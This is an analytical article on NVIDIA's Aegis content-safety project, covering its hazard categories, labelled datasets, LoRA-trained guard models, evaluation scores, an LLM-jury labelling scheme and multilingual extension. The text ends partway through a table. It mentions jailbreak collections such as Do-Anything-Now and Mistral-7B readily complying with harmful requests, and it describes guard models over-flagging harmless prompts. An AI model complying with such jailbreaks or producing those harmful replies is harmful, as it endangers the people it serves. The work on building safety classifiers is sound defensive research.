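# NVIDIA Aegis: content safety categories, datasets and guard models

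## What Aegis is and which content it counts as unsafe

Aegis is an NVIDIA project on moderating conversations between people and language models. It consists of a list of unsafe content categories, datasets of conversations labelled with those categories, and guard models trained on the datasets. A guard model labels a user's message, a chatbot's reply or both as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA researchers introduced Aegis in April 2024 and published a second version in January 2025. The company has since continued the work under its Nemotron brand.

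A developer can also train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this with people's ratings of answers, while Constitutional AI uses a set of written principles. Both methods build the rules into the chatbot's weights. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) object in *AEGIS* that such training takes enormous resources, that developers have to specify the harmful content beforehand, and that attackers still get past it. A guard model leaves the chatbot unchanged. It checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and the application determines what to do with the verdict. The developer can then change the rules without retraining the chatbot, but has to run a second model that can also make mistakes.

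### Llama Guard, the starting point

NVIDIA built on Llama Guard, a guard model that Meta released in December 2023. Existing moderation tools at the time, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, were a poor fit for chatbots. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Llama Guard* that none of these tools treated a user's request and a chatbot's answer as separate problems. Each tool also enforced one fixed policy, and customers could not retrain it because they could access it only over the internet.

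Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model for classification. The input has four parts: an instruction to check either the user or the chatbot, a numbered list of unsafe categories with guidelines, the conversation, and the required output format. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the Criminal Planning category.

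Because the category list is part of the input, an operator can edit it. Meta trained the model to respect such edits by deleting categories from some training examples. When it deleted every category that a text violated, it changed the label to "safe". An "unsafe" verdict from this kind of model therefore means that the text is unsafe under the supplied list.

NVIDIA objected that Meta had not fully released the training data for its 2023 Llama Guard model, so outsiders could not build on that data. Ghosh and colleagues also found the model's six categories too coarse, because one covered all sexual content, whether or not it involved minors, and another combined violence with hate. The criticism of the categories applies only to the 2023 model. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has fourteen categories, including separate ones for child sexual exploitation and for hate,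 according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025).

### LoRA and the scores

NVIDIA trains its guard models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. NVIDIA's *Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2*, the model card (the description published with a model) for the second Aegis guard model, lists a rank of 16 and an α of 32.

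Most results for guard models are given as precision, recall and F1, and a perfect model scores 1 on each. Suppose a test contains 100 messages, 40 of them unsafe, and a guard model flags 50, of which 30 are unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, 30/50 = 0.60. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the model flagged, 30/40 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

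These figures depend on a threshold. Many classifiers output a probability that a text is unsafe, and someone has to choose how high it must be for the text to be flagged. To avoid this choice, researchers can plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUPRC). On Meta's own test prompts, Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.764 for OpenAI's API, but at a threshold of 0.5 its recall was 0.250 and its F1 was 0.389. The API ranked the messages fairly well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for this data. AUPRC requires probabilities, which Meta could not get from GPT-4 or from Microsoft's moderation service.

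### Releases and names

NVIDIA has renamed its models and datasets more than once, so the same guard model appears under several names. The 2025 model is called AegisGuard in the research paper. NVIDIA previewed it as *llama-3.1-8b-aegis-v2*, then renamed it NemoGuard, and now calls it Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2.

| Version | Date | Model names | Base model and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
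| Aegis 1.0 | April 2024 | Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0 and -Permissive-1.0 | Llama Guard; Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-Dataset-1.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | January 2025 | AegisGuard; then Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B-ContentSafety; now Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; Aegis 2.0 dataset, now Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 |
| Safety Guard v3 | August 2025 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; multilingual data |
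| Reasoning 4B | Before June 2026 | Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | A 4-billion-parameter model; Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning Dataset |
| Nemotron 3 | March 2026 | Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Multimodal data (text and images) |
| Nemotron 3.5 | June 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Gemma-3-4B-it, from Google; text, images and reasoning traces |

From Aegis 2.0 on, release dates vary by platform. According to NVIDIA's *Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2* (2025), the company released that model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on January 15, 2025 and in its own catalogues on July 2. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3* (2025) gives August 1 and October 28, 2025 for the successor, which handles nine languages.

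The category list has changed much less than the models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) accepts images and customer-written rules, but its standard mode still uses the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy.

### The categories

A guard model's taxonomy is the list of content categories it has to detect. NVIDIA compared the taxonomies of OpenAI, Perspective and Llama Guard, kept what they had in common, and then decided which categories to split and which to add. For version 2.0, it also drew on a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The 12 core categories correspond to the three older taxonomies as follows.

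| Core category in Aegis | Counterpart in the older lists |
|---|---|
| Violence | OpenAI; Llama Guard (merged with hate) |
| Hate/Identity Hate | OpenAI; Perspective ("identity attack"); Llama Guard (merged with violence) |
| Sexual | OpenAI; Llama Guard |
| Sexual (minor) | OpenAI (a subcategory of sexual) |
| Suicide and Self Harm | OpenAI; Llama Guard |
| Harassment | OpenAI; Perspective ("insult") |
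| Threat | Perspective; OpenAI (under hate and harassment) |
| Profanity | Perspective |
| Guns and Illegal Weapons | Llama Guard |
| Controlled/Regulated Substances | Llama Guard |
| Criminal Planning/Confessions | Llama Guard (planning only) |
| PII/Privacy (personally identifiable information) | None |

Ghosh and colleagues made the splits partly for commercial reasons, as they expected customers to want to moderate narrow categories separately. They separated harassment from hate to match NVIDIA's own rules on protected characteristics. They added confessions to Criminal Planning because a perpetrator might disclose a crime to a chatbot, and catching this could help prevent something worse. They took the definition of Guns and Illegal Weapons that annotators received word for word from Llama Guard.

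Version 2.0 has nine further "fine-grained" categories: Illegal Activity, Immoral/Unethical, Unauthorized Advice, Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy, Fraud/Deception, Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism, High Risk Government Decision Making, Malware, and Manipulation. These came from annotators' notes. When a text seemed unsafe but fitted none of the 12 core categories, the annotator chose "Other" and added a note on the hazard. NVIDIA later sorted the notes into standard categories. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way of discovering risks that nobody had listed in advance.

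That is only partly right, since annotators could also pick from preset suggestions, and some of the nine categories may come more from those suggestions than from the data. There was also little evidence for the categories at first. The 2024 paper reports 132 labels of "Other", compared with 2,979 for Criminal Planning/Confessions. Version 1.0 already had nine such categories, but version 2.0 replaced Economic Harm with Manipulation.

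Some of the added categories overlap with the core ones. The written policy places theft under Criminal Planning, but in NVIDIA's example for Nemotron 3.5, the expected label for a question about stealing money is Illegal Activity. Developers whose application treats these two categories differently would need to test which one their guard model returns.

### The written policy

A category name does not settle where the line runs, so NVIDIA wrote a safety policy that lists, for each category, what a text "should not" do and what it "can" do. For Controlled/Regulated Substances, the rules amount to this:

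- **Should not:** encourage or help people to traffic in, consume or use such substances, with tobacco and alcohol named alongside illegal drugs and cannabis; help people to make them where that is illegal.
- **Can:** discuss the use of these substances, describe their chemistry and effects, and explain how manufacturers produce them, short of step-by-step instructions.

The policy text supplied to the model bans helping people to consume alcohol, which, taken literally, covers a cocktail recipe. Llama Guard's version and the definition NVIDIA gave its annotators both included the word "illegally". The model's text drops that word, so the model has a broader rule than the people who labelled its training data.

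In version 1.0, the firearms entry lists "the arguments for and against firearm ownership" under "should not", which would make an ordinary political debate unsafe. This is probably a slip, since the entry has no "can" heading. The Threat entry also lacks one, and it forbids an explanation of what a threat is. Version 2.0 includes the heading in both entries and permits both kinds of text. But Ghosh and colleagues describe the version 1.0 text as the verbatim prompt, and if it was, the Llama Guard models they trained were given the ban as printed.

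Other rules are broad, perhaps on purpose, and stayed broad in version 2.0. Profanity covers swearing aimed at nobody and has no "can" clause, so swearing in a crime novel's dialogue violates it. The hate category includes text that is merely distasteful, if it causes others grief, anger or fear. A message in which someone confides an intention to self-harm violates the Suicide and Self Harm category, although the same entry says that such a person should receive information about health resources. An application that only blocks what its guard model labels unsafe would block the message without providing that information.

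### Needs Caution

Annotators could label a text Needs Caution if it was too ambiguous to classify as safe or unsafe. The example in their instructions is "Off-course you want to hurt me!" (*sic*), which could be a joke, a line from a story or a plea for help. Whoever trains the guard model decides whether to count these texts as unsafe, which gives a "defensive" model, or as safe, which gives a "permissive" one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that video game players would tolerate more dark humour than users of a business product.

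Of the 29,048 human-labelled examples in Aegis 2.0, 15,012 have a majority label of unsafe, 10,196 of safe and 3,840 of Needs Caution. The share of unsafe examples is 52% on the permissive reading, which counts Needs Caution as safe, and 65% on the defensive reading, which counts it as unsafe. NVIDIA published one permissive and one defensive model for version 1.0, but all the version 2.0 models in the 2025 paper are permissive.

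The written policy makes the purpose of the Needs Caution label somewhat unclear. Its entry covers text that one cannot call safe on the information given, which fits that purpose. But it also covers text that is toxic, unethical or against social norms in general, which is a judgement about content rather than missing context.

The Needs Caution label also explains why NVIDIA's category counts disagree. Aegis 2.0 has 24 labels. Twelve core categories, nine fine-grained ones and Other make 22 unsafe labels, and the remaining two are Safe and Needs Caution. The prompt for the V2 model lists 23 categories under a heading for unsafe content because it includes Needs Caution as the thirteenth, even though the model learned to treat that category as safe. NVIDIA's model card gives 23 unsafe categories plus Safe and Needs Caution, which counts Needs Caution twice. NVIDIA also advertises 23 safety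 categories for its later model, *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*.

### Does a finer list catch more?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the longer list not only names hazards precisely but also makes the model better at telling safe content from unsafe. They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same examples with three kinds of prompt: the names of the core categories, the names of all the categories, or the core categories with their full written policies. They repeated each run with three random seeds and averaged the F1 over four tests: user prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, prompts and replies from the test set of WildGuard, a rival guard model, and replies from XSTest, a suite that tests for exaggerated caution. They then repeated the comparison with added examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests.

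| Categories in the prompt | Average F1, Aegis 2.0 data alone | Average F1, with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core names only | 0.787 | 0.813 |
| All names | 0.803 | 0.808 |
| Core names with written policies | 0.793 | 0.812 |

The claim rests on the first column of scores, where the full list beats the core list by 0.016. Most of that gain comes from XSTest, where F1 rose from 0.789 to 0.847, but results also varied most between seeds on that test. On the OpenAI dataset, the full list did worse, at 0.759 against 0.789. Once the training data included refusals, the core list scored 0.005 higher overall, which is too small a difference to count in its favour but doesn't support the full list either.

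NVIDIA attributes the gain to hazards in the WildGuard data that are missing from the core list, such as phishing, malware, unauthorized advice and privacy violations. However, privacy is a core category, and the full list added less than 0.02 on the WildGuard tests. A simpler explanation is that the wording of the list matters little once the model has been trained on enough of the right examples. Without any Aegis training, the base model averaged 0.738 with the full list in its prompt, so training accounts for far more of the final score than the choice of list.

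The written policies also had little effect on the average. Compared with bare core names, they raised it by 0.006 without refusal examples and lowered it by 0.001 with them. They made the prompts much longer, and an epoch (one pass through the training data) took about an hour instead of 12 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1 can already interpret a hazard's name and needs examples only to learn the nuances. That may be true of familiar hazards like violence or drugs, but it is less likely for a customer's unusual house rules, which a list of names can't convey. These four tests did not cover such rules.

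NVIDIA released the V2 model with the full list of category names. A reasonable argument for this, independent of F1, is that an application often has to tell the user why it blocked a request, and "Malware" is a more useful answer than "Other".

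## How the Aegis datasets were collected and labelled

NVIDIA wanted conversations in which people ask a chatbot for harmful things and it sometimes complies. It wanted them labelled by people and licensed for commercial use. It took prompts from existing datasets, used a language model to write the replies, and paid annotators to label the resulting conversations.

### Version 1.0

The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences about harmlessness. NVIDIA kept only the users' messages and generated new replies with Mistral, an open model. The items take four forms: a user's message alone, a message with a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the chatbot), a message with one reply, and a conversation of several turns.

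Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled the items. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering. They volunteered for the work and signed an acknowledgement that they would see adult content. At least three annotators labelled each item, and they could not see each other's labels. Annotators could assign several categories, but were instructed to choose the smallest set that fitted and to judge the whole text rather than single words. The instructions included the annotator's own discomfort with the text as one cue.

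NVIDIA divided the data into 11 chunks, and a quality team audited 10 to 15% of each. Project leads sent annotators corrections with short explanations. Annotators had at least one full working day between batches to revise their own labels.

Agreement between annotators was about 74%, but Ghosh and colleagues do not define the figure. If it is the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same label from safe, unsafe and Needs Caution, random guessing in the proportions of the final labels in version 2.0 would give about 41% agreement. The 74% would then be a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which is respectable for such a subjective task but leaves many items contested. It would be a better result if annotators had to match on the exact category.

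The 2024 paper lists 10,085 items as Safe and 3,461 as Needs Caution. Some of the most serious hazards are rare, with 190 items for Suicide and Self Harm, 91 for Threat and 66 for Sexual (minor). (The paper's category counts add up to 26,133, although it gives a total of 26,541.) The test split has 1,199 items. With the same proportions, it would contain about four threats and three items on the sexual abuse of minors, too few to measure a guard model's performance on those categories.

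### What version 2.0 added

For version 2.0, NVIDIA added prompts from three more sources. Do-Anything-Now is a collection of jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a chatbot into dropping its rules) that people had posted online. AART contains adversarial prompts from AI-assisted red-teaming, and Do-Not-Answer contains questions that a chatbot should decline. A language model wrote the AART prompts, so Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right when they contrast their real-world prompts with the synthetic ones in other datasets.

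Mistral-7B again generated the replies, and NVIDIA did not check whether they were coherent. In the paper's sample dialogue, someone asks how to send a bomb by post, and the reply rambles about Amazon parcels and fake ID cards. Mistral-7B also complied so often that the data contained few refusals. Newer chatbots refuse most harmful requests, so a guard model has to classify a refusal as safe even when it mentions the harmful subject. NVIDIA therefore prompted Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, to decline harmful requests in several ways: refusing outright, offering other help, explaining the consequences, giving educational information, or steering towards a safer topic.

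| Part of Aegis 2.0 | Samples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 16,880 | People |
| Prompts with Mistral-7B replies | 12,168 | People for the dialogue; language models for many of the replies |
| Prompts with Gemma-2-27B refusals | 5,200 | Synthetic labels, all "safe" for the refusal |
| Total | 34,248 | People labelled 29,048 |

With the full category list in the prompt, the refusals raised F1 on XSTest replies from 0.847 to 0.883. They lowered it from 0.771 to 0.757 on the replies in WildGuard's test set (WildGuardTest) and from 0.876 to 0.866 on those in Aegis 2.0's test set.

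The public release has 832 fewer rows than the dataset in the paper. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) audited the files before training their own classifiers on them and counted 33,416 rows: 30,007 for training, 1,445 for validation and 1,964 for testing. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) lists the same splits in round numbers, so the smaller size is not a recent change. In 990 of the rows, the file has only the word "REDACTED" and a pointer to an outside corpus in place of the prompt.

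### One label for two speakers

Annotators gave each dialogue a single label because NVIDIA thought that labelling prompts and replies separately would be too cumbersome. When a user asks for something harmful and the chatbot refuses, the request makes the whole dialogue unsafe, so the refusal is labelled unsafe too. A guard model trained on such data would learn to flag refusals of harmful requests.

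NVIDIA then split each dialogue's label into one for the prompt and one for the reply. If the majority of annotators called a dialogue safe, both the prompt and the reply count as safe. If the majority called it unsafe, the prompt counts as unsafe, and a jury of three language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B) votes on whether the reply is safe. If the verdict is unsafe, the reply receives every category that any of the three models assigned.

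In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's locked shed and take her bicycle. The chatbot declines and suggests asking to borrow it. Two annotators choose Criminal Planning/Confessions and the third chooses Needs Caution, so the dialogue is labelled "unsafe" by two votes to one, and the prompt gets the same label. Two of the jury's models then classify the reply as safe and one classifies it as unsafe, so the final labels are "unsafe" for the prompt and "safe" for the reply. Without the jury, the reply would also have been labelled "unsafe".

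Ghosh and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models on replies with labels from different sources.

| Source of the reply labels | F1, WildGuardTest replies | F1, XSTest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue labels alone | 0.511 | 0.521 |
| Jury, core categories in the prompt | 0.753 | 0.789 |
| Jury, all categories in the prompt | 0.771 | 0.847 |
| WildGuard | 0.758 | 0.926 |

The paper mainly compares the first two rows. Its appendix implies that the model with dialogue labels had all the categories in its prompt. If so, the third row is the fairer comparison, and the jury helped even more. Either way, the gain is far larger than any NVIDIA got from changing the category list. Ghosh and colleagues describe the result with dialogue labels as no better than chance.

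The rules correct the labels on replies but not on prompts. Under NVIDIA's rules, an "unsafe" vote on Meta's tiger dialogue would make the user's harmless question unsafe too. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a prompt which draws out a harmful answer should count as unsafe, which makes sense for jailbreaks. But Mistral-7B readily gave harmful answers, so an ordinary question could be labelled unsafe because of a bad reply.

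There are signs that this happened, though none is conclusive. Alderete and colleagues found 165 prompts in the training data that are labelled "safe" in one row and "unsafe" in another. Different replies to the same prompt could explain this, and so could disagreement between annotators. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a rival guard model from the company Astroware, reviews that model's errors on seven test sets, including both Aegis ones. It concludes that most of the harmful prompts the model had apparently missed were harmless and had been mislabelled. Astroware has an interest in that conclusion, and the conclusion covers all seven test sets together, so it doesn't give an error rate for Aegis.

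### How far to trust the jury

To choose the jury, NVIDIA considered four language models and eight prompt templates, which differed in how they described the categories and in whether they included the whole conversation or only the reply. It compared the models' verdicts with WildGuard's on 2,000 random examples and picked the combination that correlated best. It left out the fourth candidate, its own Nemotron-4-340B, because that model's verdicts were very close to those of the two Mistral models.

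Ghosh and colleagues say they built a jury, rather than use WildGuard directly, because of WildGuard's licence. WildGuard's judgements still determined which labels NVIDIA accepted, although the labels themselves are not WildGuard's. The paper also describes both of the ablation's test sets as in-domain for WildGuard, so some of the jury's apparent accuracy may come from matching WildGuard's tendencies. That can't explain most of the gain, because labelling polite refusals as harmful is wrong under almost any policy. But the ablation provides little evidence of how often the jury would agree with people.

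Comparing the results with human labels would have been a better check, and a few thousand human-labelled replies would have been enough. The three models may also share blind spots, since two come from the company whose model generated the harmful replies and the third generated the refusals.

### Other weak points

Mistral-7B wrote every harmful reply in version 2.0. Ghosh and colleagues list this reliance on one model as a limitation of the dataset and recommend adding replies from others. The refusals make the problem somewhat worse because all 5,200 are safe and come from Gemma-2-27B. A guard model could therefore learn to recognise Gemma's style instead of the substance of a refusal, a possibility neither paper tests.

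Both papers report 86,736 annotations, 11 chunks and 74% agreement. That is 3.3 annotations per item for the 26,541 items of version 1.0, but 2.99 for the 29,048 human-labelled items of version 2.0, just under the stated minimum of three. NVIDIA probably copied the figures from the first paper without updating them, in which case the agreement on the newer items, including the jailbreaks, is unknown.

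The test split overlaps with the training data. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows (11%) share a prompt with a training row, and that 34 of these have the opposite label in the training data. A model trained on Aegis 2.0 therefore has an advantage on the repeated prompts over models that were not. They reported the overlap in September 2026, and the issue was still unresolved when they published in October.

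They also found that the file of refusals repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts that are already in the main training file. Adding the file raises the share of unsafe prompts from 51% to 59%. For a model trained on prompts alone, the refusals add nothing but this imbalance, so the file is better left out. Alderete and colleagues kept it in, and suspect that it contributed to their models' tendency to flag harmless prompts that look dangerous.

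Ghosh and colleagues also note that the data is mostly English, that the jury's models may have biases about gender, race or culture, and that the annotators' own backgrounds may have influenced their decisions on ambiguous texts. They were still collecting more data on threats and on the sexual abuse of minors. In the model card for the V2 guard model, NVIDIA answered "None of the Above" when asked what measures it took against unwanted bias.

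### The case for using the data

Despite these problems, a company wanting to train its own guard model had few alternatives when Aegis 2.0 appeared. Ghosh and colleagues compare it with three other training sets. ToxicChat has human labels but no risk categories, and its replies come from Vicuna, whose training data ruled out commercial use. WildGuardMix is much larger, with 92,000 samples, but also lacks categories, and GPT-4 generated 85% of its training split, which restricts what a company may do with it. BeaverTails has human labels in 14 categories, but its replies come from Alpaca-7B, which was trained on output from OpenAI's models.

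Aegis 2.0 has human labels, risk categories and a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with attribution. NVIDIA's lawyers checked the licences of the prompt sources, and NVIDIA generated the replies using only models whose terms permit commercial use. These are strong practical reasons to use the dataset, even if its labels are no better than those of other datasets.

The claim that humans labelled the data holds for prompts and whole dialogues, but only partly for replies. Alderete and colleagues counted human reply labels on only 4,682 of the 30,007 training rows. Many of the other rows have no reply, but where there is one, a language model labelled it. The dataset therefore provides mostly human judgements of users' messages, but anyone using it to moderate a chatbot's answers depends heavily on the jury of language models.

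### From English to nine languages

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA extended the English data to Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. Hiring expert annotators in each region would have been expensive, so NVIDIA automated the whole process, which has four steps.

1. **Separating.** A language model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, sorts the samples into those tied to a particular culture and those that are not. A question about how to rob a house is generic, while a request for a joke about Jews is cultural. GPT-4o agreed with 95% of these decisions.
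2. **Adapting.** Mixtral-8x22B rewrites the cultural samples for the target region, still in English, by changing names, food, festivals or ethnic groups while keeping the intent. For India, the request becomes one for a "Sardar" joke, which is aimed at Sikhs. A jury of four models then labels the new text, and NVIDIA keeps it only if the majority verdict matches the original label.
3. **Translating.** Google Translate converts the text into the target language. Joshi and colleagues preferred it to a language model partly because it does not refuse to translate harmful text.
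4. **Filtering.** The text is machine-translated back into English, and NVIDIA's V2 guard model labels both the original and the back-translation. If the two labels differ, NVIDIA discards the sample. Another language model rates the quality of the translation, with a low bar for passing.

NVIDIA also generated about 10,000 English jailbreak samples and translated them. The finished dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on each stage of the data and averaged each model's F1 scores (here on a scale of 0 to 100) over eight multilingual tests.

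| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only (the V2 model) | 64.22 |
| Plain translation | 81.69 |
| With cultural adaptation | 82.78 |
| With jailbreak samples as well | 83.12 |
| With quality filtering as well | 84.17 |

Plain translation accounts for most of the improvement. Cultural adaptation, which gives the method its name, adds 1.09 points, and about four-fifths of that comes from two of the eight tests. On one of them, the prompts of the PolyGuardPrompts benchmark, the English score rose by 3.7 points, almost as much as the average gain over all nine languages. There is no obvious reason why adapting samples for Thailand or India would help that much in English, so the gain could come from more varied training data or chance differences between training runs. On the other test, XSafety, the English score barely changed while the other languages improved, as one would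 expect if the adaptation worked. The results suggest a cultural benefit, but the evidence is weak.

The adaptations are of middling quality. GPT-4o rated them 3.74 out of 5 on average, and Joshi and colleagues report that Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or made only superficial edits. They checked a small subset by hand, but no human labelled the new data.

The labels therefore depend on other guard models even more than the version 2.0 labels do. The jury of four includes the V2 model, which was trained on the English dataset and so may repeat its mistakes. It also includes PolyGuard, a competing guard model whose commercial use Joshi and colleagues question because its training labels came from GPT-4o. The back-translation filter relies on the V2 model alone. It removes a sample if the model labels the two English texts differently, but the sample passes if the model makes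 the same mistake on both.

The multilingual test set has 17,676 samples, exactly nine times the 1,964 in the English one, so NVIDIA seems to have carried over every English test item, presumably including those that share a prompt with the training data. NVIDIA also kept the category list fixed, so the process can place known hazards in new settings but cannot reveal hazards that only people in Thailand or India would recognise.

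## Training the guard models and running them in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA trained its first guard models on 11,000 examples, less than half of the version 1.0 data. Ghosh and colleagues started from Llama Guard and replaced Meta's categories in the prompt with their own categories and written policies. They trained the defensive and permissive models separately, each with LoRA at rank 16 for three epochs on eight V100 GPUs. They also tuned a general-purpose NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters, at rank 32 for ten epochs, but only in a defensive version.

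| Test set | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The two Llama Guard variants have almost the same AUPRC, so they rank texts by danger about equally well. They differ mainly in how dangerous a text must be before they flag it as unsafe. An operator with access to the model's probabilities could probably get much the same effect by adjusting the threshold of a single model.

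The choice between a defensive and a permissive model depends on which mistake would do more harm. A defensive model suits a homework helper for children, where missing a threat is worse than blocking a joke. A permissive model suits a tool for writing crime fiction, where users would soon give up if it kept blocking dark scenes. An operator who wants a defensive version 2.0 model would have to train it.

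### The 2025 recipe

AegisGuard starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues trained it at rank 16 for three or four epochs and counted Needs Caution as safe. Each epoch took about 15 minutes on eight A100 processors. The initial learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 100 times the one used in 2024, possibly because a general chatbot has more to learn about moderation than Llama Guard did.

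Doubling the rank doubles the number of weights that LoRA trains, and that number also depends on which matrices LoRA corrects. NVIDIA applied LoRA to seven kinds of matrix in every layer of the V2 model and to the output layer. With Llama 3.1's dimensions, that comes to about 44 million trained weights, or 0.5% of the model.

For Safety Guard v3, NVIDIA halved the rank to 8 and added trained weights only to the query and value matrices, two parts of the mechanism that relates words to each other. This leaves about 3.4 million trained weights, a thirteenth as many as before, though the model handles nine languages instead of one. The base model is already multilingual, so the added weights mostly have to adapt it to NVIDIA's labels.

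### The prompt and the answer

V2 and v3 use nearly the same prompt. In the earlier example of the bicycle in a neighbour's shed, where the chatbot declines to help, the guard model would receive this, in outline:

```text
[Instruction to rate both messages under the policy]
S1: Violence.
S2: Sexual.
...
S23: Immoral/Unethical.
[The question about the shed and the chatbot's refusal]
[The required output format]
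```

A correct answer would be:

```json
{
  "User Safety": "unsafe",
  "Response Safety": "safe",
  "Safety Categories": "Criminal Planning/Confessions"
}
```

The guard model always returns the first field. It omits the second if there is no reply to judge, and the third if everything is safe. One call labels both messages, whereas the original Llama Guard needed a separate instruction for each. But the answer has only one category field, so if both messages are unsafe, it doesn't show which categories apply to which message. The model may also change a category's capitalisation, as in NVIDIA's example for v3, where the prompt lists "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and the model returns the name in lower case. Software that looks for particular categories should therefore ignore case.

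### Categories the model was not trained on

As with Llama Guard, an operator can add a category, such as "financial advice", by writing it into the prompt. This can work because the base model has already learned roughly what the term means, and fine-tuning has trained it to compare conversations with a list. But if the list is the same in every training example, the model can learn what NVIDIA considers unsafe without using the list. Meta dealt with this by deleting categories from some examples.

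NVIDIA added a second task, topic following. The data consists of 1,080 long dialogues in nine domains. Each dialogue has its own instructions for the chatbot, such as helping a user book an eye examination without diagnosing anything. NVIDIA inserted off-topic messages into the dialogues, such as a question about trends in digital payments while a customer is closing a bank account. The model has to decide whether each user message fits that dialogue's instructions, so it can't rely on a memorised list.

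Ghosh and colleagues then wrote policies for four new categories and generated prompts that broke or respected them.

| New category | F1, AegisGuard | F1, with topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Sexual or otherwise unsuitable image prompts | 0.699 | 0.772 |

All four scores rose, but part of the gain could come from the prompt format rather than the extra data. The topic-following model was trained on prompts with full written policies, while the best AegisGuard model was trained on prompts with only category names. The first three categories are also not entirely new, because Aegis 2.0 already has examples labelled Unauthorized Advice.

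The topic-following model averaged 0.816 on the four standard tests from the comparison of category lists, compared with 0.812 for the model trained with written policies and refusals but without these dialogues. The dialogues therefore seem to help mainly with unfamiliar rules. NVIDIA trained the released V2 model on both tasks.

### Guard models that give reasons

A customer's policy may contradict what the guard model learned in training. For example, a game studio might allow insults that the Aegis policy forbids. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tested whether a guard model handles such conflicts better if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, conversations with their correct labels and had it explain each label. They removed explanations that were repetitive or mentioned having been given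 the answer, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest.

| Model trained on WildGuard's data | F1, standard tests | F1, custom policies | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.019 s |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 | about 0.026 s |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 | about 0.051 s |

Reasoning makes little difference on standard tests. The gain on custom policies comes almost entirely from CoSA, a benchmark whose policies can conflict with ordinary safety rules, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. Topic-following data also raised the score of the model that reasons in one sentence to 0.876 on custom policies, about as high as full reasoning without that data. An operator could therefore use one-sentence reasoning to get most of the benefit and avoid most of the delay.

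The times in the table are averages for batches on eight A100 processors, so they are a better guide to running costs than to how long one user waits. A full explanation averages about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a single sentence about 15. At 100 tokens a second, the full explanation would take three seconds, a long pause before a chatbot begins to answer.

Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model that can run with or without reasoning. On custom policies, it scored 0.868 with reasoning and 0.855 without. NVIDIA gave the same two modes to Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, released in November 2025, and trained it on one-sentence explanations. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks how to shoplift and the chatbot refuses. The guard model explains that the request seeks help with theft and that the reply is a refusal, then labels the request "harmful" and the reply "unharmful".

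An operator can give Nemotron 3.5 a written policy that lists allowed and disallowed behaviour. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks which supplements might reduce cholesterol. The request would be unsafe under the default policy, but the model labels it safe because the supplied policy allows general health advice.

NVIDIA's own scores for this model give little reason to leave the reasoning on by default.

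| Custom policy | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
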